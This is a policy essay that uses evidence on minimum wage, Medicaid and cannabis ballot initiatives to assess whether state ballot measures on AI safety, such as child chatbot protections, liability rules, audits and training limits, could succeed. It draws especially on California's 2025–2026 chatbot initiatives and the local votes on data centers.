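Some Democrats hope that a popular measure will bring their supporters to the polls and help their candidates. Kelly Hall, then the Fairness Project's director, raised the question of whether this works in a 2023 podcast interview published by Daily Kos, and conceded that there was "not a ton of super-scientific research into that." She said nobody knew whether just having a minimum wage measure on the ballot helped. She thought it did help when candidates also endorsed the measure, but cited no study.

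The closest research concerns the policies themselves. In *Minimum Wages and Voting*, Huet-Vaughn (2023) studied state and county minimum wage increases of at least 50 cents, using county results for the US House from 1992 to 2018 and for governors from 1990 to 2018. The average increase raised a full-time minimum wage worker's earnings by about 25%. Neither Democrats' share of the vote nor turnout rose afterward, and his estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest gain for Democrats.

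Huet-Vaughn also surveyed people before and after many states raised their minimum wages on January 1, 2022. Some respondents thought a higher minimum wage and another stimulus check would benefit their communities equally. Where the wage had just gone up, more than twice as many of these respondents knew when the last check had come as knew when the last wage increase had taken effect. The checks were older, but they came straight from the government, while a raise arrives in an employer's paycheck. He concluded that voters don't reward a benefit they hardly notice.

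A ballot campaign may make a minimum wage increase easier to notice, and his study doesn't isolate increases that voters passed themselves. It also doesn't test whether a measure raises turnout when it is on the ballot. But when voters pass an increase over legislators' objections, it isn't obvious why they would thank any politician for it.

Medicaid expansion may have raised turnout slightly. Clinton and Sances (2015), in *The Politics of Policy*, compared similar counties in states that had and hadn't expanded Medicaid, and found slightly more voters in the expansion states. No state had yet expanded Medicaid by initiative, so this was an effect of the policy rather than of a ballot campaign. In Maine, turnout in 2017 was higher than expected for a year with no candidates on the ballot, according to an American Prospect article summarized in the University of Maine's *Fried quoted in American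 Prospect article on Maine's Medicaid expansion campaign*. But three other questions were on the same ballot, and one election can't show how many people voted because of Medicaid.

### What it cost to cover one person

A donor deciding whether to pay for a Medicaid campaign could estimate its value like this:

Cost per person = campaign cost ÷ (chance of winning × chance that the law survives × number of people covered)

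Maine's campaign cost $2.67 million. The state expected about 70,000 people to gain coverage, according to JURIST's *Maine expands Medicaid by referendum with 60 percent approval* (2017). If we guess that in early 2017 the measure had a 70% chance of winning and then a 90% chance of surviving the governor and the legislature, its overall chance of success was 63%. A donor could then have expected the campaign to cover 44,100 people, at about $61 each in campaign spending. Using the estimate of 80,000 people in Route Fifty's *Maine Becomes 1st State to Expand Medicaid by Ballot Vote* (2017) lowers the cost to $53 each.

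This assumes that those people would never have been covered without the initiative, which was unlikely in Maine. As Route Fifty noted, the legislature had already voted for expansion nearly half a dozen times, and only Governor Paul LePage's vetoes had stopped it. Term limits forced him out in January 2019. Without the initiative, his successor, who supported expansion, could probably have signed a bill that year and begun coverage by about January 2020. On that assumption, the campaign gave Mainers roughly one extra year of coverage.

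The length of time matters more than any other number in the estimate:

| How much sooner coverage began | Cost per person per year of coverage |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $121 |
| 1 year | $61 |
| 3 years | $20 |
| 10 years | $6 |

Missouri's campaign cost $10.8 million, four times as much as Maine's, and Rocco puts the state's coverage gap at roughly 230,000 people. With the same 63% chance, that is about $75 a person, slightly more than in Maine. But Missouri's legislators refused to pay for expansion even after voters had passed it, so it is reasonable to think they would not have expanded Medicaid themselves for ten years. On that assumption, the campaign cost about $7 for each year of a person's coverage, compared with $61 in Maine. A campaign in a friendlier state may be more likely to win, but it achieves less if the legislature was about to expand Medicaid anyway.

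The estimate for Maine leaves out any value the state's example had for later campaigns. Counting that would make the campaign look better, while counting volunteers' time and the lawsuit that followed, which are also left out, would make it look worse. The largest omission is the cost of the care. Ballot campaigns look so cheap to donors because taxpayers pay for nearly everything afterward. If care averaged $6,000 a person, covering 70,000 people would cost $420 million a year, most of it federal money, and the campaign's budget would be less than 1% of the first year's bill.

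Taxpayers may get considerable value for the money. Rocco cites an estimate that Medicaid expansions save one life a year for every 239 to 316 adults who gain insurance. If 70,000 people gained insurance, that rate would mean 220 to 290 lives saved a year. The real figure for Maine is probably lower, because some of the people who enrolled would have had other insurance.

### National policy

Congress has not followed the states on wages. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since before the Fairness Project began. In November 2020, nearly 61% of Florida's voters approved a $15 minimum. Four months later, the US Senate rejected a $15 federal minimum by 58 votes to 42, and both of Florida's senators voted against it.

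The Medicaid ballot program began too late to help save the Affordable Care Act in 2017. Maine voted in November, after Republicans in Congress had repeatedly failed to repeal the law, NBC Boston reported at the time. If anything, the repeal fight helped the program. One person quoted in the American Prospect article thought it was good for Maine's campaign because it reminded people what was at stake.

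By 2025, when Congress again considered large cuts, seven more states had expanded Medicaid by popular vote, most of them with Republican senators. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued publicly against cutting Medicaid, then voted for the final bill, which spared the 90% federal match. The ballot wins may have made some Republicans more cautious about the match, but their effect can't have been very large. Early estimates for the seven states total about 850,000 people, while expansion already covered some 11 million nationwide before Maine voted. Many other Republican senators also represented states whose own governments had chosen to expand.

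Cannabis provides the best evidence that state ballot initiatives can affect national policy. The Justice Department's April 2026 order moved cannabis sold under a state medical license to a less restrictive schedule, and that category exists only because states created it, beginning with California's initiative in 1996. Nineteen states set up their medical programs by initiative, and legislatures in many others followed. The order came 30 years after California's vote, and in that time national support for legalization rose from 25% to about 70%. The state laws probably contributed to that rise and certainly benefited from it, but no study described here separates the two effects. Congress has still not legalized cannabis, and the order did not extend to adult-use sales.

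## Which features would carry over to AI safety measures

Sponsors filed five AI initiatives in California in 2025, according to Ballotpedia, but none reached the ballot. Local campaigns got further, and in November 2026 dozens of cities and counties voted on data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

### California's chatbot initiatives

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots, AI programs that simulate a humanlike relationship. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other tech companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Common Sense Media promised in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety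 Legislation* to try again in the legislature in 2026. Later that October, its founder, James Steyer, also filed a ballot initiative.

Steyer's draft would have kept children from using AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots, and required risk labels on products that children were likely to use. It would have created new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children from AI or social media. It would also have stopped students from using smartphones at school, according to the California Secretary of State.

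On December 5, OpenAI filed a milder competing initiative. It would have required chatbots to tell minors they were talking to AI, and companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Newsom had signed a law with similar rules that October. CalMatters reported that critics thought OpenAI wanted to block stronger protections. Under a clause in each initiative, if both passed, the one with more votes would cancel the other. OpenAI could therefore have defeated Steyer's measure without persuading anyone to vote against it, as long as its own passed with more votes.

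On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest of its kind in the country and quoted Steyer as saying competing measures would have confused voters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped the joint measure would become a model for other states, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

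The merged measure required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and pay for a yearly independent audit. It dropped the school phone ban, Steyer's plan to let families sue, and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The filed text, in the California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. Families could still sue under the existing chatbot law. The text also preserved individual claims for actual harm under other state laws, but not class actions.

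Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's definition of "severe harm," which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. In a letter to lawmakers, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California said the definition left out mental and emotional distress. They were largely right. Other clauses dealt with eating disorders and emotional dependence, but the yearly risk assessment had to cover only physical injury.

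John Bennett, who directs CITED, also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that usually worked with him. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said advocates normally begin with a very strong proposal and bargain down in the legislature. He also disliked requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to change the law, because new dangers might appear within a year or two. Steyer's original draft had required only a simple majority.

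The campaign went on hold in February after Common Sense Media met with the opposing groups, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was the campaign committee's only funder. More than two dozen organizations then asked the company to withdraw the measure altogether. Adam Billen, co-director of Encode AI, an AI policy nonprofit that joined the request, said OpenAI held all the legal authority over the filing. In Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*, he described the paused initiative as a threat because OpenAI could pay for signatures and ask voters to override lawmakers if they passed something it disliked.

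OpenAI had enough money to make that threat credible. Ballotpedia put the average cost of a California petition drive in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that price, the 546,651 signatures needed to put a statute on the ballot would cost about $8.2 million.

Steyer had said in January that he would rather have the legislature act, because that would save the cost of a campaign. In March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) endorsed a new bill by three Democratic lawmakers. Steyer's original initiative expired on July 7 for lack of signatures, and the merged one expired on August 21.

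Newsom signed the bill on September 10. Supporters called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. Newsom signed it with other child-safety bills, including a ban on "addictive" social media for teenagers, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported. The law is closer to Steyer's draft than the merged initiative was:

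| | Steyer's draft | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | No AI products with "unacceptable risk" for children; risk labels | Age estimation, parental controls, yearly audits | Age verification, parental controls, crisis support, incident reports |
| Harm covered | Actual harm to children | Mainly physical injury | Includes harm to mental health |
| Accountability | New penalties in lawsuits | Attorney general enforces the new duties | Companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures |
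| Votes needed to amend | Simple majority | Two-thirds of each chamber | Simple majority |

OpenAI helped negotiate Adam's Law and supported the final bill, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, didn't have to comply because it doesn't allow users under 18.

The initiatives probably made legislators act faster, as wage initiatives had in California and Massachusetts. It is less clear whose position they strengthened. OpenAI failed to hold legislators to the terms of the merged text, but Adam's Law might have been stricter if the company had never been able to threaten them with an initiative.

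Two other California initiatives dealt more directly with advanced AI. Alexander Oldham's would have created a commission to review companies' safety plans, with the power to stop a company from expanding its AI's capabilities if its plan was inadequate. Oldham withdrew the measure three weeks after the state cleared it for signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Poornima Ramarao proposed similar powers over nonprofits that had become for-profit companies, as OpenAI had partly done. She appealed openly to wealthy donors, but her measure expired in August. A sponsor in Colorado also withdrew an AI initiative before its first hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation*.

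### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, the side that favored limiting data centers won 40 of 41 local votes. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 successful measures to restrict or oppose data centers, including 17 full or partial bans. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have supported data centers. The side favoring limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. It had won all six earlier votes that year.

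This is a better record than any of the three state programs had, but the votes were concentrated in a few places. Ohio held 21 of the 41, and nine of the measures were nonbinding. In July, *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (Tandanpolie, 2026) described rural Ohioans gaining momentum in their effort to put the largest data centers to a vote. People are most likely to organize where a company wants to build, so these results don't measure national opinion.

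They also have little to do with AI safety. Bonatesta's count doesn't cover voters' reasons, but the measures suggest local ones. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. Someone could vote for that requirement because of water or electric bills without having an opinion about AI. A company that can't build in Grove City can also train the same model somewhere else.

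The votes are more useful as evidence about campaigning. Residents could see exactly what they stood to lose, and they could organize neighbors with the same problem. An AI safety group that joined them would gain allies but might lose the support of unions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, quoted Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions: "Data centers will be built." Losing union support would be expensive, since unions helped pay for the minimum wage campaigns.

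### Four kinds of AI measure

A proposal to protect children has very different prospects from one to limit training, the computation that produces an AI model. Two other kinds of proposal fall between them. One would make developers of the largest models publish safety plans and submit to audits, and the other would make companies liable for harm their AI causes. Here is a rough judgment of how far each has the features that helped earlier programs:

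| Feature | Protecting children | Safety plans and audits | Liability | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority before the campaign | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Benefit voters already understand | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Weakly |
| Text other states can reuse | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| State can act alone | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Local groups with money at stake | Few | Few | Trial lawyers | People near data centers |
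| Weak opposition | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Early results others can see | Some | Some | Slowly | Hardly any |
| Able to last a decade | With updates | With updates | Yes | Doubtful |

### Support before the campaign

Stanciuc reported in late October 2026 that more than 70% of voters polled in Iowa and Ohio supported AI safety measures, and that voters there ranked these measures above winning the AI race. Iowa doesn't allow citizens' initiatives, so of the two states, only Ohio's voters could pass such measures that way.

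Older polls had similar results. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. That question is better than most because it included a drawback, but it combined safety with data security, and some people may have cared only about data security. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* cites a survey by the magazine The Argument in which 72% to 79%, depending on the kind of advice, said AI companies should be liable for their chatbots' advice.

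A liability measure that started at 72% support could lose ten points, about as much as Medicaid expansion seemed to lose in Idaho and Utah, and still pass easily. But AI companies have a lot of money, and the opponents of Medicaid expansion had little, so a closer comparison may be the California health care initiative that fell from 70% to 27% after insurance companies advertised against it.

Many people who agree with an AI safety rule in a survey may not care about it very much. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that only 46% of Californians surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about family members using AI for companionship, and 43% were not. The survey came before the publicity around the California initiatives, but 46% is low for an AI issue with some of the most upsetting stories.

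Klaus and colleagues add that undecided voters tend to vote no and look to politicians, businesses and unions for guidance. Of the 2,152 initiatives that Californians had submitted since 1911, 19% reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, or about one in 15 overall.

Limits on training are the hardest to judge. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development in general, but voting for a law that would stop a particular company from building its next model is a bigger step, especially after that company has warned about lost jobs and tax revenue.

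### A benefit voters already understand

Medicaid campaigners could point to a neighbor without insurance, and wage campaigners could name the new hourly rate. Child-safety campaigners can similarly point to families who say chatbots harmed their children. Liability is also easy to explain, because most people know what it means to sue a company over a dangerous product.

A published safety plan offers the voter much less. Few people will read it, and its main benefit is a lower chance of an accident that hasn't happened. In the Effective Altruism Forum post, a tech founder new to the field argues that AI safety advocates make this problem worse by talking first about human extinction, which the founder considers the argument least likely to move people to act. The founder suggests starting with concrete harms. The post includes no test of this, but successful Medicaid campaigns also talked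 about rural hospitals and taxes instead of health policy in general.

A law about the harms that persuade voters may leave out the ones its sponsors fear most, much as Washington's cannabis law left out home growing. A chatbot law for teenagers, for example, does not address models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Voters have already considered at least one measure to prevent a catastrophe. Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group with ties to effective altruism, funded a Denver initiative to support research on pandemic preparedness, according to the forum's entry on *direct democracy*. Denver's voters rejected it in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. One city vote is weak evidence, but it suggests that fear of a disaster may not be enough to pass a measure.

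### Text that other states can use

Missouri's Medicaid drafters could use almost the same key clause as Oklahoma's. A law on safety plans would be even easier to copy, because it would apply to the same few companies in every state.

Winning in a second state would achieve less for AI safety measures than it did for Medicaid expansion. Missouri's expansion offered coverage to people whom Oklahoma's could not help. But if one state makes an AI company publish its safety plan, people in every state can read it, so a second state with the same rule gets no new document. The second law would mainly be a backup in case the first was repealed or struck down, and would let another attorney general enforce the rule. Campaigners for this kind of law might therefore do better to spend all their money on one large state.

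Child-safety laws benefit more from being passed in state after state, because a company can limit protections to users in the states that require them. One state's law may still change what companies do nationally. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, said she believed Adam's Law would "set the standard for AI youth safety."

States that copy a measure's text also copy its legal weaknesses. Laws that require websites to check users' ages face strong free speech challenges, according to MultiState, and a ruling against one state's law could endanger every similar law. Liability measures would need more rewriting than the others because each state has its own rules on negligence, damages and class actions.

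### A state acting alone

A state can regulate AI products even if the companies that make them are based elsewhere. California's farm animal law, Proposition 12, covered eggs sold in the state, wherever the hens lived. An AI law could similarly cover any model offered to a state's residents. A company might respond by withdrawing its model from a small state, but withdrawing from California or Florida would be much harder.

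Limits on training are different because they apply to something a company does before it has any customers and can do elsewhere. Oldham's commission would have had more influence than most because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California. In a state without developers, a training limit would restrict nobody unless the state also banned the sale of models trained in breach of it. Some supporters of such limits have gone to Congress instead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

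The federal government could also override state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to start legal challenges to state AI laws his administration considered too burdensome, though the order left lawful child-safety rules to the states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California was still passing AI laws in September 2026. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a review published on November 25, described Washington as "taking aim" at them. A campaign that begins now should plan for the possibility that its law won't last until the next election.

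Cannabis campaigners also faced conflicting federal law, but they had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. A state could stop punishing cannabis users, and the federal government had too few agents to replace the local police. An AI law imposes duties on companies, any of which can ask a court to block it. Putting the law in the state constitution wouldn't help, since federal law overrides state constitutions too.

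These risks are smallest for child safety, which has support in both parties and which the order treated as a matter for states. Liability may also be fairly safe, because state courts have always handled most injury cases. A state limit on AI training would be the most obvious target.

### Allies with money at stake

Hospitals helped pay for Medicaid campaigns because expansion brought them paying patients. No large industry would gain as clearly from AI safety measures. Auditors would get more work from an audit requirement, but few firms specialize in auditing AI models. Parents and teachers would be trusted messengers for a child-safety measure, though they have little money to give.

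Trial lawyers are the best candidates, since a liability law would let them bring more cases. Their involvement would probably also draw plenty of opposition from businesses that fear lawsuits in general. Sponsors in California already fight over such questions through ballot initiatives. The California Secretary of State's list of failed 2026 initiatives includes one to make rideshare companies liable for more passenger injuries and one to protect people's right to contract with a lawyer.

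AI safety campaigns would therefore depend more on philanthropists than Medicaid campaigns did. The early cannabis campaigns also relied on a few rich donors, with considerable success. But those donors had no equally rich opponents, whereas AI safety donors would face some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Opponents with money

In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million to pass California's Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and they won. They spent more than ten times what Altria spent to defeat Montana's tobacco tax. CalMatters compared OpenAI's campaign to the Proposition 22 campaign.

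AI executives have also begun spending on politics. According to Forlini, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state AI laws. A small part of such a fund could buy more advertising on one initiative than both sides together bought in most of the Medicaid campaigns.

Companies oppose some rules more than others. In 2025 OpenAI favored a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and a year later it was helping write one. It could accept age checks and crisis support at a fairly low cost. Companies have more reason to resist liability, which could bring large, unpredictable payments. A training limit could threaten the whole business of a company that depends on building better models.

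Rivalry between companies could help AI safety measures. In 2024, AI and technology companies disagreed over Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed. A measure that one major developer supported would be harder to portray as an attack on the industry, but a company's support usually comes with changes to the text, as Common Sense Media found.

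California's initiatives also showed that a company can file a weaker measure on the same subject, with a clause that cancels the stronger one. Opponents of Medicaid expansion didn't use this tactic. Sponsors of an AI measure would need enough money to fight both a "no" campaign and a friendlier-looking alternative.

### Results the next state can see

Oklahoma's Medicaid campaigners could point to states where people had already gained coverage. AI campaigners would have less to show and might have to wait longer before they could show it.

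The merged California initiative illustrates the delay. If voters had approved it in November 2026, companies would have had to assess the risks to children starting around June 2027. Audits could begin only 180 days after the attorney general issued detailed regulations. If those took a year, companies would submit their first audit reports in about September 2028. The full reports would be confidential, and the state would have another 90 days to publish short summaries, so campaigners elsewhere would probably not have seen the summaries before the November 2028 election.

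Even then, they would mostly learn whether companies had followed the rules. If a law prevents a disaster, people see nothing happen and may reasonably wonder whether the danger was real. Medical cannabis, by contrast, had the advantage that voters could see little of the predicted harm had appeared. An AI law could benefit in the same way if companies predict they will have to leave the state and then stay, but this would show only that the law was affordable.

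Liability produces more visible results, since a court case has a plaintiff, an injury and a verdict. But cases take years, and companies often settle them privately. Child-safety laws could produce useful figures sooner if companies had to publish incident reports in a standard format.

### Ten years is a long time in AI

The Medicaid sequence took five years, and 16 years passed between California's first medical cannabis law and the first adult-use wins. An AI ballot program started ten years ago would have begun about six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its first draft would probably no longer be worth copying.

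Medicaid campaigners wanted laws that legislators couldn't change, because covering the same group of people would still make sense in ten years. AI campaigners also have to worry that a law legislators can't change could become outdated. Bennett's objection to the two-thirds rule applies to any AI measure that depends on what today's products do. But if legislators can easily update a measure, they can also easily gut it, as Missouri's did with sick leave.

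One compromise is to let a simple majority strengthen the law and require a larger one to weaken it. Companies would sue over which changes strengthen it, and courts would have to decide. Arizona's rule that amendments must further an initiative's purpose already gives courts there a similar task.

Drafters can also avoid technical details. Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures," a standard that judges can apply to products nobody has invented yet, so liability may last longest of the four. Safety-plan laws can last too if they require companies to describe their current precautions instead of listing the precautions in the statute. A training limit set at a fixed amount of computing power would become outdated as developers found ways to build equally capable models with less. Oldham's draft gave the decision to a commission, which could adapt but would be an attractive target for industry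 lobbying.

The initiative process itself looks fairly secure for now. Sabino counted seven states whose voters sided with direct democracy in November 2026.

### The case for trying anyway

In his 2019 talk *U.S. Ballot Initiatives as a Pathway for EA Policy*, Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, recommended ballot initiatives to effective altruists as a way around legislatures. He noted that voters often pass policies their elected representatives oppose. He estimated that a campaign usually costs $400,000 to $12 million and takes one to three years, and that states repeal fewer than 5% of successful initiatives. A movement with few political connections could hire lawyers and canvassers more easily than it could win over Congress.

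Hurford's main example was animal welfare, and he didn't discuss AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded AI safety research, had given $4 million to the campaign for Proposition 12, which passed. Washington's legislature then passed its own cage-free egg law because campaigners had threatened an initiative. Hurford advised choosing states with enough of an animal industry for the law to matter, but not so much that opposition would be overwhelming.

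Much of this applies to AI. Donors with an interest in AI safety already have experience with initiatives, and one to three years is fast enough to be useful even if a ten-year program isn't. Hurford's advice about choosing states needs changing, because what matters for most AI laws is how many customers a company has in a state, not how many employees. A large state with few AI companies, such as Ohio or Florida, might offer influence without as many local jobs for opponents to defend. (Florida's 60% requirement and signature costs would still be a problem.)

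Initiatives also avoid governors' vetoes. Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and Assembly Bill 1064 after California's legislature passed them. Governors' vetoes also led to California's medical cannabis initiative and Maine's Medicaid vote. But Newsom later signed Adam's Law and a law on transparency for the largest AI models, so by late 2026 campaigners in California could get a lot from the legislature for much less money than an initiative would cost.

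Hurford's figures are probably too optimistic for AI. His upper estimate of $12 million would leave less than $4 million for the campaign after a typical California petition drive, and opponents might spend 20 times that. His repeal rate also doesn't count laws that legislators weaken without repealing. When a moderator asked about weakened laws, he gave the same estimate, 5% or less, but officials resisted or altered Medicaid expansion in five of seven states. Those fights were unusually partisan, so the rate for AI laws could fall between these two figures.

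A loss could set the cause back. Proposition 19 lost in California and still gave cannabis donors useful information, but AI campaigners may not have six years to try again, as cannabis campaigners did. Companies would quote the result to legislatures considering similar bills. Support for AI rules is high in polls but untested in campaigns, so sponsors should first poll the exact ballot wording alongside the arguments opponents are likely to make. Such a poll costs thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a campaign. Sponsors should be prepared to stop if support falls below about 60%.

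A group that does have the money may do best to use a ballot measure as a bargaining tool. It could spend about $8 million collecting signatures for a popular liability measure in California, then offer to withdraw it before the state's deadline in exchange for a bill. It would need to be ready to pay for an election campaign if lawmakers refused, because companies would soon notice a bluff. Before meeting with OpenAI, it would also have to consult its allies and decide which parts of the text it would give up.
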